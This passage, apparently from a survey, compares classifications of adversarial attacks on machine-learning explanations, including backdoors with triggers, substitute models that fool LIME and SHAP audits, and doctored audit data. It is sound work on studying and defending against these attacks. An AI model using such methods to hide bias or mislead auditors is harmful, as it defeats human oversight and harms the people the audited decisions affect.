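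In everyday photographs, the expertise needed to notice a wrong label can vary even within one picture. Vadillo and colleagues altered an ImageNet photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, so that ResNet-50 labelled it "Kuvasz", "white wolf" or "Labrador retriever", and kept the heatmap on the animal each time. Many people couldn't tell a Great Pyrenees from a Kuvasz, though some of them might object to the wolf. A second photograph contained both a curly-coated retriever and a suit, and the altered version received the label "suit" and a heatmap over the suit. Knowledge of dogs doesn't help an observer notice this change, because the picture does contain a suit. The label is wrong only because the dataset's creators chose the dog as the main subject, so the deception is fairly mild.

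They also attacked an explanation that shows the three training images of the predicted class that the network represents as most similar to the input. They changed a Labrador's label to "Doberman" and steered the explanation towards three Doberman images that resembled the original picture and contained a similar dog. They classify this as A.3, a wrong class with an explanation the observer may accept. The examples always come from the predicted class, so changing the class replaces all three images. Judged by what changed, this is a dual attack, because both the prediction and the explanation are different. A.3 depends on whether a person would find the explanation acceptable, even if it has changed.

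### What the observer adds, and what a focus on inputs leaves out

Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, also approach attacks through the input. They describe explanations "distorted (attacked) by minor input perturbations", without reference to an observer. This is enough for a researcher who wants to know how stable an explanation method is on a given network, because the change in the explanation can be measured without considering who will read it. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff would be deceived also needs the information that Vadillo and colleagues ask for.

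Including the observer makes classification less reproducible, though. Two people can place the same altered X-ray in different cases if they have different radiologists in mind. Vadillo and colleagues concede that it is hard to formally define agreement between explanations or quantify a user's expertise. Cases A.1 to A.3 can give the consistent results that Howard and Longstaff require only if the attack's description specifies the observer, which published descriptions often omit.

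The framework's assumption that the original explanation was right is also a problem. In the earlier example of the max function, an observer who knows that either feature alone was enough for a "yes" would disagree with the gradient explanation both before and after the attack flips it. The framework has no case for an attack that replaces one bad explanation with another.

Vadillo and colleagues limit their scope mainly to altered inputs and local explanations. Three of the five test cases do not alter the input: the retrained networks, the doctored data behind the partial dependence plot, and the misleading rules shown to law students. The journal version does not treat the rules as an adversarial attack, but it cites them under A.1.1 as a way to hide bias. It also cites Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger's backdoors under A.1, A.2 and A.3, although planting a backdoor requires changing the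 model.

These citations are possible because the conditions for each case involve only the outputs, the true class and the person's judgement, so they would apply equally to an altered image and a retrained network. However, the label doesn't show what the attacker changed, which Noppel and Wressnegger treat separately from their grid of objectives. Someone defending a loan system needs to know about this limitation, because checking applications for tampering won't help if the attacker has changed the model.

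Cases A.1 to A.3 can't describe what an observer notices about a partial dependence plot, because there is no single input x whose class the observer could judge and no single prediction f(x) for the explanation to support or contradict. An auditor can still notice that something is wrong with the plot, for instance by comparing the dataset with the original records.

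## Baniecki and Biecek on what the attacker changes

Baniecki and Biecek classify attacks by what the attacker changes, without considering the observer. Their survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024, and they revised the preprint in July 2025. They first ask whether an attack changes the data, the model, both, or the explanation itself.

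All five test cases fit this scheme. Ghorbani and colleagues, who altered photographs, and the attackers who doctored the dataset behind the partial dependence plot changed data. Heo and colleagues changed the model. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger's backdoors change both the data and the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani changed only the explanation that the law students saw.

### Ten attacks in one notation

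Baniecki and Biecek write each attack as a change followed by its consequences. A small x stands for one input and a capital X for a dataset. An arrow marks an adversarial change, such as a small disturbance of an input. The sign ≈ means that two things are similar, and ≠ means that they differ, for instance that two heatmaps look different. In this notation, the ten most common attacks are:

| Attack | Change | Consequences |
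|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | x → x′ | g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) and f(x) ≈ f(x′) |
| Data poisoning, e.g. biased sampling | X → X′ | g(f, X) ≠ g(f, X′) |
| Data poisoning in training | X → X′, so f_θ → f_θ′ | g(f_θ, X) ≠ g(f_θ′, X) |
| Backdoor: fooling | X → X′, so f → f′; also x → x′ | g(f, x) ≠ g(f′, x′) and f′(x) ≈ f′(x′) |
| Backdoor: red herring | X → X′, so f → f′; also x → x′ | g(f, x) ≠ g(f′, x′) and f′(x) ≠ f′(x′) |
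| Backdoor: full disguise | X → X′, so f → f′; also x → x′ | g(f, x) ≈ g(f′, x′) and f′(x) ≠ f′(x′) |
| Model manipulation, e.g. fine-tuning | f_θ → f_θ′ | for every x in X: g(f_θ, x) ≠ g(f_θ′, x) and f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ′(x) |
| Adversarial model against a local explanation | f → f′ | for some x in X: g(f, x) ≠ g(f′, x); for every x in X: f(x) ≈ f′(x) |
| Adversarial model against a fairness metric | f → f′ | g(f, X) ≠ g(f′, X); for every x in X: f(x) ≈ f′(x) |
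| Trust manipulation | g → g′ | g(f, X) ≠ g′(f, X); for every x in X: g′(x) ≈ f(x) |

In an adversarial example, the attacker changes one input so that the explanation differs while the prediction stays about the same. The earlier function max(3·x1, 3·x2) fits this row, because swapping the values 0.51 and 0.50 flipped the gradient but left the output unchanged.

In biased sampling, the attacker changes the explanation by changing the dataset used to compute it. The model stays the same, so the formula needs no condition on the predictions. Laberge and colleagues attacked global SHAP explanations this way by biasing the selection of data points, while trying to keep the selected data close to the original distribution. The formula does not include this closeness requirement, and only the arrow, which stands for an adversarial change, distinguishes the attack from a legitimate update of the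 dataset.

When the attacker poisons the training data, the victim trains on the changed data and ends up with changed parameters. For this row, Baniecki and Biecek cite attacks on fairness metrics, which measure how differently a model treats groups of people. Solans and colleagues, for example, added training examples that made a model discriminate against a chosen group. So g can stand for a fairness metric as well as an explanation.

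In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the model before it goes into use and later adds a trigger to the input. Only the explanation changes in the fooling variant, both the explanation and the prediction change in a red herring, and only the prediction changes in full disguise. The formulas compare the altered model's predictions with and without the trigger, but they compare its explanation for the triggered input with the original model's explanation for the clean input.

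None of the three backdoor formulas requires the altered model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, although this defines a backdoor. Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to highlight the frame of nearly every picture. That network would count as a fooling backdoor if the "trigger" were any harmless sticker, because the label would stay the same and the explanation would differ from the original network's. Also requiring f′(x) ≈ f(x) and g(f′, x) ≈ g(f, x) for clean inputs would exclude it. The formulas also assume that the backdoor enters through poisoned data, whereas *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* describes building it by modifying the model.

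In model manipulation, the attacker changes the parameters so that every explanation changes while every prediction stays about the same. Published attacks can do harm without achieving this for every input. Heo and colleagues' frame attacks failed on some images and were designed to preserve overall accuracy rather than each prediction.

An adversarial model has to change the explanation for only some inputs, so anything that satisfies the formula for model manipulation also satisfies the one for an adversarial model. The two attacks differ in method. In model manipulation, the attacker fine-tunes the existing model (trains it further), while in an adversarial model attack, the attacker builds a substitute for it.

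Slack and colleagues used an adversarial model to attack LIME and SHAP, which both query a model on artificial inputs. The substitute model kept the biased predictions on realistic inputs but behaved differently on artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair. In an example about violent crime in US communities, the model relied on the percentage of white residents, but the SHAP explanation ranked an irrelevant feature above it. The attack works because the condition f(x) ≈ f′(x) applies only to inputs in X, so the two models can disagree on inputs outside it.

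Trust manipulation changes the explanation method but not the data or the model. The condition g′(x) ≈ f(x) makes sense because Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations were sets of rules, which can classify an input themselves. It requires the rules' classifications to match the model's, as theirs nearly always did. Neither condition involves trust, so the formula would hold even if every reader rejected the new explanation.

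### What 25 published attacks had in common

Baniecki and Biecek also list 25 works and record what each one changed, how, and on what kind of data and model. A second list covers 21 works on defence, and links each defence to at most two attacks that it might address. Counting the entries in both lists gives:

| Strategy | What changes | Attacks | Attacks with a linked defence | Defences linked to them |
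|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | data | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Data poisoning | data in 4, data and model in 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model manipulation | model | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Adversarial model | model | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Backdoor | data and model | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Membership inference | nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust manipulation | explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Thirteen of the 25 attacks change only data, six change only the model and three change both. The last column adds up to 20 because two of the 18 linked defences count under two strategies.

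Eleven attacks used only images, ten used only tabular data and three used both. In the one remaining study, which used text, Sinha and colleagues attacked integrated gradients and LIME explanations of two language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Most of the image-only studies used ImageNet. Baniecki and Biecek count eight of eleven, though their own list shows nine.

Of the 25 attacks, 14 were specific to neural networks. Baniecki and Biecek label the other 11 "black-box", meaning that they could apply to any predictive model. The label does not describe what the attacker can see. They conclude that most attacks assume the attacker knows the model is a neural network, though the majority is narrow.

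Twenty works attacked only local explanations, four attacked only global ones, and one attacked both. Four of the five attacks on global explanations poisoned a dataset, and the fifth used trust manipulation. None used an adversarial example, which makes sense because altering one input among thousands hardly moves an average. Baniecki and Biecek point out that an attack on local explanations can also change a model's behaviour globally, and that an attack on a global explanation can disturb local ones, which might help someone detect it.

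### Attacks that had no clear defence

Eleven of the 18 linked defences respond to the early image-altering attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues or of Dombrowski and colleagues. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained networks to keep their integrated-gradients explanations unchanged under small changes to the input. Rieger and Hansen averaged the results of several explanation methods, so that an attack aimed at one of them had less effect on the combined explanation.

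Another five defences respond to the attack by Slack and colleagues, mostly by changing how LIME or SHAP generates its artificial inputs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues drew them from the neighbourhood of the input being explained. Carmichael and Scheirer generated them in the usual way, then scored how abnormal each one was and discarded the outliers.

Only one defence, by Wicker and colleagues, is linked to Heo and colleagues' retrained networks. It belongs to a group of methods that provide certificates, or proofs that no adversarial explanation exists within a given set of inputs or model weights. A certificate is stronger evidence than a failed attack, because a different attacker might succeed, but it covers only that set.

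Baniecki and Biecek linked no defence to any backdoor or data-poisoning attack. They named at most two attacks per defence, so a missing link doesn't prove that no defence would work. But they singled out six attacks as unaddressed, and all six were backdoor or data-poisoning attacks. They also had little to report on explanations of language models, or on concept-based explanations, which relate a prediction to human ideas such as stripes instead of to pixels.

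For language, La Malfa and colleagues developed a defence that explains a prediction using the fewest words needed to keep it unchanged, even if an attacker makes limited changes to the other words. But no defence was linked to Sinha and colleagues' attack. The list of defences also includes a user study, in which Schneider and colleagues showed 140 crowdworkers manipulated explanations and asked whether a model had judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly. Their 3,500 answers indicated that many people could be deceived. This is broader evidence than Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of 41 law students provided, though the task had less at stake.

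### What later work has added

Researchers have since narrowed some of these gaps. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, from 2024, offers the most direct defence against backdoors. It proposes normalising the values in each channel after every convolution layer, the kind of layer that detects local patterns in an image. The defence works while the model makes predictions and needs no further training, but it relies on convolution layers, which limits which networks it can protect.

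Ordinary backdoor defences protect explanations poorly. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020), which Baniecki and Biecek's list omits, describes a backdoor that moves the highlighted area of a saliency map without changing the prediction. The trigger was a moiré pattern, the rippling seen in photographs of screens. None of the established backdoor defences tested against it worked.

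There still seems to be no defence designed specifically against doctored audit data. Auditors can check the data against the original records only if they can get those records. Baniecki and colleagues wrote in 2021 that one could call the lack of robustness a "security breach" in critical domains.

The clearest progress is on text. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) presents an attribution method for classifiers that combine predictions from many random subsets of the input. Its certificates cover whether the words an attacker changed will appear among the features listed as important. The default test used 10,000 subsets, each leaving out 80% of the words, and a confidence level of 99%. The guaranteed detection rate rose when the explanation listed more words or the method used more subsets, and fell when the attacker could change more words. Computing the attributions and certificates added less than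 half a second. The guarantee doesn't extend to a language model that reads the whole text once.

Researchers have developed new attacks on concept-based explanations and have also tried to make these explanations more robust. The attacks usually target TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects pictures with and without stripes and trains a linear classifier to separate them by the network's internal values. The direction that separates them represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the network's zebra score rises when the internal values move in that direction.

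An attacker can change this score by altering only the example pictures, without changing the network. *GCAV* (2025) reports a test in which altered pictures of dots produced internal values closer to those for stripes. The TCAV score of "dotted" for the class zebra rose from 0.52 to 0.96 at one layer of GoogleNet. *GCAV* proposes a concept vector that gives consistent results across layers, and reports that it resisted the attack better, though the case study covers only one concept and one class. A month later, *Concept activation vectors* (2025) presented another attack on TCAV and noted that researchers still lacked a systematic understanding of how robust the method was.

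Part of the weakness comes from counting each picture as a yes or no. Suppose the zebra score rises at a rate of 0.001 for all of 100 pictures. The TCAV score is then 1. If the rates shift to −0.001, the TCAV score drops to 0, although the network's behaviour has hardly changed. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no counts with smooth scores, which would keep both results near the middle unless the analyst set a very sharp transition. This makes the method more stable against small accidental shifts, but it doesn't guarantee protection from an attacker who can make large ones.

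### Where the classification breaks down

Membership inference doesn't fit a classification based on change. Shokri and colleagues used feature attributions to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues did the same with counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ to change the model's decision. Neither attack alters the data, the model or the explanation, so Baniecki and Biecek enter a dash under "changes". They acknowledge that these attacks exploit explanations instead of attacking them. Dropping the two works would leave 23 and make the list more consistent.

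The names of the attacks cause a more serious problem, because they refer to different kinds of things. "Data poisoning" refers to what the attacker changes, "fine-tuning" to how the attacker changes it, "backdoor" to how the resulting model behaves, and "trust manipulation" to the effect on a reader. One attack can therefore have two correct names. Zhang, Gao and Su, who poisoned training data to alter explanations, appear under the fooling backdoor in the table of formulas and under data poisoning in the list of works. By Howard and Longstaff's standard, people classifying an attack should reach the same result each time, but Baniecki and Biecek classified this one in two ways. Under either name, the attack changes the data and, through the data, the model.

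The word "data" is also broad, covering both a single altered photograph and a doctored audit dataset, even though checking incoming photographs would not protect the audit. The first division groups the two together, while the formulas use x for the photograph and X for the dataset.

The formulas allow more outcomes for some changes than for others. Backdoors have three rows, depending on whether the prediction, the explanation or both change. Adversarial examples have only one, in which the prediction must stay the same and the explanation must differ. Yet Baniecki and Biecek's nine adversarial examples include an attack by Zhang and colleagues that changed the prediction and kept the explanation close to the original. Vadillo and colleagues' attack on a Covid-19 X-ray, which produced the label "normal" and a new heatmap, also fits no row, because it changed both outputs without changing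 the model. The classification could cover both attacks if it recorded the outcome separately from what the attacker changed.

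## Noppel and Wressnegger on objective, attack point and scope

Maximilian Noppel and Christian Wressnegger, security researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), classify an attack's outcome separately from what the attacker changes. Their classification can therefore combine any outcome with any change, which Baniecki and Biecek's ten formulas don't allow. They presented it in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*. An "SoK" ("systematization of knowledge") is a type of review paper, and this one is separate from the review of privacy attacks mentioned in the first section. Noppel revised and extended the classification in his doctoral dissertation, which he defended in April 2026. His web page, *Dr. Maximilian Noppel*, lists its three dimensions as the attacker's capabilities, the scope of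 the attack and the type of attack.

### Knowledge, constraints and an objective

Noppel and Wressnegger write every attack as an optimisation problem:

min over A(K) of obj, subject to ω₁ ∧ … ∧ ω_N

A is the attacker and K is what the attacker knows, such as the model's weights, the explanation method in use, or some of the original inputs. The objective, obj, is a number that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. Each ω is a constraint, and ∧ means that the attack must satisfy all of them.

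Ghorbani and colleagues' altered photographs fit this form. K included the network's weights, obj fell as the two explanations moved apart, and one constraint kept every pixel within ε of its original value. Ghorbani and colleagues also made keeping the label unchanged a constraint, but Noppel and Wressnegger would make it part of the objective.

The 2024 paper distinguishes three attack points, the input, the model and the whole system, and the typical constraints differ between them. An attacker who changes inputs usually has to keep the change small. For images, the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, reflects human perception better than a limit on each pixel does. Some attackers need one change that works on many inputs, such as a fixed patch, and some can change only part of each input. In the dissertation, Noppel adds attackers who can raise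 values but not lower them. He also points out that the attacker need not see the input, since a tampered sensor could add a pattern to every picture it takes.

An attacker who changes the model may be able to alter only its weights or to replace it with a model of any design. Attacks on predictions have faced tighter limits, such as altering only a few bits or taking effect only after someone compresses the model. Noppel and Wressnegger think similar limits are easy to imagine for attacks on explanations, but the usual constraint is that the altered model must pass for the original in checks before deployment.

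The system S takes an input and returns a prediction and an explanation. An attacker who controls the whole system can tamper with the explanation while the original model still makes the predictions, so no prediction changes. One published design prepares several unbiased models and, for each input, explains the one whose prediction is closest to the biased model's.

The general form includes K, the attacker's knowledge, but Noppel and Wressnegger's tables of published attacks have no column for it. Their "white box" and "black box" columns describe the explanation method under attack, so they don't show what the attacker had to know.

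### The same accuracy or the same answers

Noppel and Wressnegger define two tests for whether an altered model can pass for the original. The first is whether it is about as accurate, and the second is whether it gives nearly the same answers, including the same mistakes.

Let F be the original classifier, F̃ the altered one, and acc the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right. The altered model is ε-accurate if

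acc(F) − acc(F̃) ≤ ε.

The fidelity of two models, also called their agreement rate, is the share of inputs for which both give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. The models are ε-agreeing if

1 − fid(F, F̃) ≤ ε.

Suppose there are 1,000 test inputs. The original model gets 900 right, the altered one gets 895 right, and they give different answers on 130. Let ε be 0.01. The accuracies differ by 0.900 − 0.895 = 0.005, so the altered model passes the first test. The models agree on 870 inputs, so the fidelity is 0.87. The altered model fails the second test because 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 is far above ε.

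The 130 disagreements could consist of 65 inputs that only the original model gets right, 60 that only the altered model gets right, and 5 that both get wrong with different answers. The first two groups nearly cancel out, so accuracy barely changes. With the same two accuracies, the models could disagree on as few as 5 inputs (if the altered model repeats every mistake of the original and adds five) or as many as 205 (if they never get the same input wrong). An accuracy check therefore puts only a loose limit on how many predictions an attacker has changed.

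Agreement is a stricter test than accuracy when both are measured on the same inputs, because accuracy can't fall unless some answers change. But Noppel and Wressnegger measure accuracy on test data and define ε-agreement over the complete feature space. For images, that space includes every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like noise. The choice of inputs matters because Slack and colleagues' substitute model differed from the biased model only on artificial inputs, so it would pass a test on ordinary data.

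The text of the 2024 paper requires the altered model to pass at least one of the two tests, although the formula puts both behind one brace and could be read as requiring both. In the dissertation, Noppel argues that accuracy is the more reasonable measure in most situations. Agreement makes sense when the attacker replaces a model already in use, whose behaviour should stay similar, but an auditor who receives a new model has no earlier answers to compare it with.

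Whether a model counts as ε-accurate also depends on the choice of ε. Heo and colleagues' frame attack on Grad-CAM reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for VGG19, 0.7 for DenseNet121 and 1.9 for ResNet50. Only VGG19 and DenseNet121 would be ε-accurate at ε = 0.01, while all three would be at ε = 0.02. The accuracy figures are not enough to determine whether any of them would pass the agreement test.

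The dissertation's definition of ε-accuracy reverses the subtraction, taking the altered model's accuracy minus the original's. Under this formula, an altered model with 10% accuracy would pass against an original with 90%, because −0.8 is below any positive ε, while one that improved by two points would fail at ε = 0.01. The accompanying text still requires that accuracy not be significantly lower, so the reversal is probably a mistake, and the 2024 formula is the one to use.

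### Alter or preserve

The objective concerns the system's two outputs, the prediction and the explanation. An attacker can alter, preserve or ignore each one. Ordinary adversarial examples alter the prediction and ignore the explanation, so Noppel and Wressnegger call them prediction-only attacks and leave them out of the classification. Combining "alter" and "preserve" for the two outputs gives four cases, of which three are attacks:

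| Type | Prediction | Explanation | What the attacker minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | att_F(S̃_F(x̃), ·) + d(S_h(x), S̃_h(x̃)) |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | L_CE(S̃_F(x̃), ·) + att_h(S̃_h(x̃), ·) |
| Dual | alter | alter | att_F(S̃_F(x̃), ·) + att_h(S̃_h(x̃), ·) |
| Not an attack | preserve | preserve | none |

A tilde marks whatever the attacker may have altered, so x̃ is the altered input and S̃ the altered system. S_F is the system's prediction and S_h is its explanation. The distance d measures how far two explanations differ. The term att_F stands for any measure that falls as the attack on the prediction succeeds, and att_h does the same for the explanation. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the system gives the reference answer a high probability, and the dot is a placeholder for that answer.

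The fourth case is not an attack because neither the prediction nor the explanation changes. A tampered model can still behave this way on most inputs, as a backdoored network should when the trigger is absent. The type of attack therefore depends on the inputs the attacker targets, and normal behaviour on all other inputs is a constraint. The two ε tests cover only the predictions, so a backdoor needs a further constraint to keep the explanations of clean images normal.

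The three variants of Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger's backdoor correspond to the three types. "Fooling explanations" is prediction-preserving, "red herring" is dual and "full disguise" is explanation-preserving. Noppel uses the general names for them in the dissertation.

These names describe the attacker's goal, which may differ from the result. The attack in "Fooling explanations" reduced the networks' accuracy somewhat on triggered images, but it is still prediction-preserving because its objective rewarded correct labels. The formulas leave out the weights that practical attacks put on each term, such as the λ in Vadillo and colleagues' X-ray attack.

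"Preserving the prediction" can mean two things, depending on whether the true label or the original model's answer replaces the dot. With the true label, the attacker preserves accuracy, and the altered model may correct the original's mistakes. With the original model's answer, the attacker preserves agreement, and the altered model has to repeat those mistakes. The 60 inputs in the example that only the altered model got right would count in its favour under the first reading and against it under the second.

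Noppel distinguishes two similar references for explanations. One is a ground-truth explanation, such as a heatmap in which a doctor has marked the relevant part of a scan. The other is the explanation that an honestly trained model would give for the unaltered input. He recommends that an attacker who wants to stay hidden preserve the second kind, because an ordinary model's heatmaps seldom match an expert's markings and a perfect match could reveal the manipulation.

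Noppel and Wressnegger compare the explanations before and after the attack, whereas Vadillo and colleagues compare the model's explanation with the one a person would give. This is the main difference between the two classifications. The flipped gradient of the max function, which fits none of Vadillo and colleagues' cases, is a prediction-preserving attack in Noppel and Wressnegger's grid. Noppel says that he excludes human perception deliberately. The grid therefore doesn't show whether an attack would fool anyone. Full disguise is a valid type even for a malware detector, where it would be pointless.

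### Untargeted, targeted and semi-targeted explanations

The scope of an attack specifies which altered explanations the attacker will accept. Suppose an explanation scores three features from 0 to 1, and the original scores for some input are (0.9, 0.1, 0.5).

In an untargeted attack, the new explanation only has to be as different as possible from the original. Noppel and Wressnegger write the term for the explanation as

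att_h = 1 / d(S̃_h(x̃), S_h(x)),

which falls as the distance grows. By ordinary straight-line distance, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are both as far as possible from the original, so the attacker would be equally happy with either. A published example is the version of Heo and colleagues' attack that took importance away from the pixels that had mattered most. The order of the remaining pixels was irrelevant, so many explanations would have served.

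A targeted attack has one fixed target explanation, r_t, for every input:

att_h = d(S̃_h(x̃), r_t).

If the target explanation r_t is (1, 1, 0), the attacker wants those three scores whatever the original explanation was. The backdoor that made a plain square appear in the heatmap of every triggered image was a targeted attack.

In a semi-targeted attack, each input has its own target, which a function μ computes from the original explanation and the input:

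att_h = d(S̃_h(x̃), μ(S_h(x), x)).

One choice of μ inverts the scores by subtracting each from 1. The target for the first input is then (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), while an input with scores (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) would have the target (0.8, 0.2, 0.6). Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger used this inversion in one of their backdoors. Heo and colleagues' attack, which swapped the explanations for "elephant" and "fire engine", is also semi-targeted, because the target heatmap depends on the picture.

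The semi-targeted formula includes two of the other cases. It becomes the targeted formula if μ always returns r_t, and the term for preserving the explanation if μ returns the original explanation unchanged. Preserving an explanation can therefore be hard to distinguish from altering it. For example, Subramanya and colleagues changed the prediction with a small patch in the image, which an unmanipulated heatmap would have highlighted. They also reduced the patch's importance in the explanation and left the rest intact. Noppel and Wressnegger classify this as semi-targeted alteration, although its purpose was to make the heatmap look as if nobody had tampered with the image.

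Noppel notes in the dissertation that scope makes sense only for attacks on several inputs, because with a single input, a fixed target and a target computed for that input are the same. Vadillo and colleagues' altered X-ray, with a heatmap spread evenly over both lungs, is an example. The attack would be targeted if the attacker wanted the same heatmap for every patient, and semi-targeted if the highlighting had to follow the outline of each patient's lungs. Two people could reasonably classify the attack differently from one image. For single inputs, Noppel instead asks whether only one explanation would satisfy the attacker or several would do so equally well.

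Some targets may also be impossible to reach. Noppel and Wressnegger give the example of an explanation in which every feature scores zero. With SHAP, the scores and the base value must add up to the model's output, so the scores can all be zero only when the output equals the base value. To test a targeted attack fairly, they suggest using the unmanipulated explanation of another real input as the target, because it is at least plausible for the model.

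### What changed in the dissertation

The most visible change in Noppel's dissertation is a fourth attack point, dataset manipulation. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger treated poisoned training data as an indirect way of manipulating the model. Noppel also softens their earlier statement that manipulating the whole system is the strongest capability, since an attacker who controls the finished system may have no access to the training data.

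The evidence that poisoned data alone can mislead explanations is still limited. Zhang, Gao and Su misled explanations by surrounding chosen training examples with poisoned ones, but Noppel says the process is demanding and affects only a few examples. He also reports on a 2024 master's thesis in which a student tried to plant an explanation-aware backdoor through the training data. The student altered every training example slightly and kept the labels correct. The victim's explanations changed as intended in some settings, but training on a different model of graphics card or presenting the data in a different order was enough to stop the attack. Random alterations to the training images, which many developers use to help a model generalise, also weakened it considerably.

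Attackers can do more with poisoned data if they also alter the input. In their composite attacks of 2025, Noppel and Wressnegger used poisoned training data to plant a trigger for the wrong prediction, then altered each input at evasion time to produce a suitable explanation. Because the scheme lists dataset manipulation as a separate attack point, these attacks count as changes to the dataset and the input. Under the 2024 scheme, they would have counted as changes to the model and the input, even though the attacker never edited the model's weights directly.

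In the dissertation, Noppel adds that an attacker could also poison the annotations used in explanation-guided learning. These annotations mark which parts of each training example should matter, and developers penalise the model when its explanations differ from them, to stop it relying on irrelevant clues such as the background of a photograph. Noppel and Wressnegger had already pointed out in 2024 that this method resembles an attack, because the model might learn to produce the expected heatmap without changing how it makes predictions.

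The dissertation also introduces explanation-only (EO) attacks, which alter the explanation without regard to the prediction. For example, an EO attacker who flipped the gradient of the max function wouldn't care if the answer changed from "yes" to "no".

The formula printed for explanation-only attacks is

min d(S_h(x), S̃_h(x̃)).

This rewards an attacker for keeping the altered explanation close to the original, the opposite of the definition. By analogy with the other types, the attacker should minimise att_h(S̃_h(x̃), ·). Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) support this reading in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. They describe the type in words as "alter" for the explanation and "ignore" for the prediction, and call it the counterpart of the ordinary adversarial example.

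This type completes the grid. Three options for each of two outputs give nine combinations. Four of them alter neither output, and the other five are the prediction-only attack and the four explanation-aware types. The categories therefore cover every possible objective for the two outputs, as Howard and Longstaff require, and the objectives don't overlap. But someone who sees only the results can't identify an explanation-only attack, because the prediction will either have stayed the same, as in a prediction-preserving attack, or have changed, as in a dual one. To classify it consistently, people need to know what the attacker was optimising.

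Noppel also divides attacks on the prediction by scope. A prediction-targeted attacker wants a particular class, such as "harmless" for a malicious app, while a prediction-untargeted attacker accepts any wrong class. Combined with the three scopes for explanations, these two scopes give 14 kinds of explanation-aware attack: three explanation-only, two explanation-preserving, three prediction-preserving and six dual.

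He also updated the tables of published attacks. The 2024 paper had one table with 31 rows, 26 for general attacks and five for fairwashing. The dissertation has three tables with 47 rows in total: 17 for attacks that change the model or the dataset, 23 for attacks that change only inputs, and seven for fairwashing. (The caption of the second table mentions model manipulations by mistake.) The number of rows differs from the number of papers, since Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 paper has three rows across two tables. Some additions are older than the original classification, such as Dimanov and colleagues' 2020 work on hiding a model's unfairness. That work is listed under fairwashing although it manipulates a model, so a reader looking for all attacks on models has to check more than one table.

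The 2024 table divided explanation methods only into white-box and black-box. The dissertation's new tables add columns for counterfactual explanations and for self-explainable models, which produce an explanation as part of making the prediction. The counterfactual column includes two attacks by Slack and colleagues that the 2024 table listed under white-box methods. The column for self-explainable models has a single entry. These models do not quite fit the classification, because its definitions are still written for a separate method that explains a finished model.

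The tables include four of the five test cases, omitting the doctored data behind the partial dependence plot. Noppel and Wressnegger limit themselves to explanations of single inputs, and the plot describes a whole dataset. They don't apply this limit strictly, since they include Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules for the bail model, which were also global. The omitted attack doesn't clearly fit the new attack point, dataset manipulation, either. Dataset manipulation means changing the model's training data, whereas the auditor's dataset was used only to compute the plot.

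Hahnemann and colleagues have since used the types to compare defences. They tested five objectives on image classifiers explained with Grad-CAM: explanation-preserving attacks, and targeted and untargeted versions of prediction-preserving and dual attacks. Most of the defences were forms of adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. The ordinary form, which ignores explanations, worked very well and outperformed defences designed for explanations. Its training took 91 to 96 seconds, compared with 589 to 607 seconds for versions that took the explanation into account. Protection against one type of attack generally carried over to the others, so a defender may not need to know in advance which type to expect. However, all the defences lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 22 percentage points. The experiments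 didn't include explanation-only attacks or attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class.

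## Classifications written for computer security

Noppel and Wressnegger classify attackers who want the explanation to look a certain way. In computer security, an attacker may also read the explanation without changing it, for instance to learn which features of a malicious file lead to its detection. Researchers who have written classifications for this field since 2020 disagree about where such attackers belong.

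### The explanation alone, or the classifier too

In *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) wrote for security experts, who need more from a detector than a yes-or-no answer. They argued that earlier researchers had attacked explanation methods only in white-box settings and had not covered the threat models that matter in security. They designed their own attack for a black-box attacker, although it targets gradient-based explanation methods.

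Their attacker can have either of two goals. The first is to mislead only the explanation method and leave the classifier's output unchanged. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, call this an I-attack, after "interpreter". The second is to mislead both the classifier and the explanation method, which is a CI-attack. An I-attack is prediction-preserving. A CI-attack is dual if misleading the explanation method means changing the explanation, as Mia and Pritom interpret it. But "misleading" could also include keeping the explanation unchanged to hide a wrong label, and the names I-attack and CI-attack don't distinguish these cases.

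The attacker uses a small dataset to estimate what typical inputs and explanations look like, then searches for the smallest change that moves a sample, or its explanation, towards a chosen target. Kuppa and Le-Khac tested the attack on three security datasets and, according to Mia and Pritom, reported a success rate of at least 97.5% for the I-attack on 1,000 test samples that included Android malware.

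Two-way divisions are still in use, though the two categories are not always the same. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change the prediction from attacks that change the explanation but keep the label. It has no category for attacks that change both. The paper measures how similar the explanations are before and after the attack, and what share of samples keep their label. It calls this share the "attack success rate", which makes sense only if the attacker wants to keep the label.

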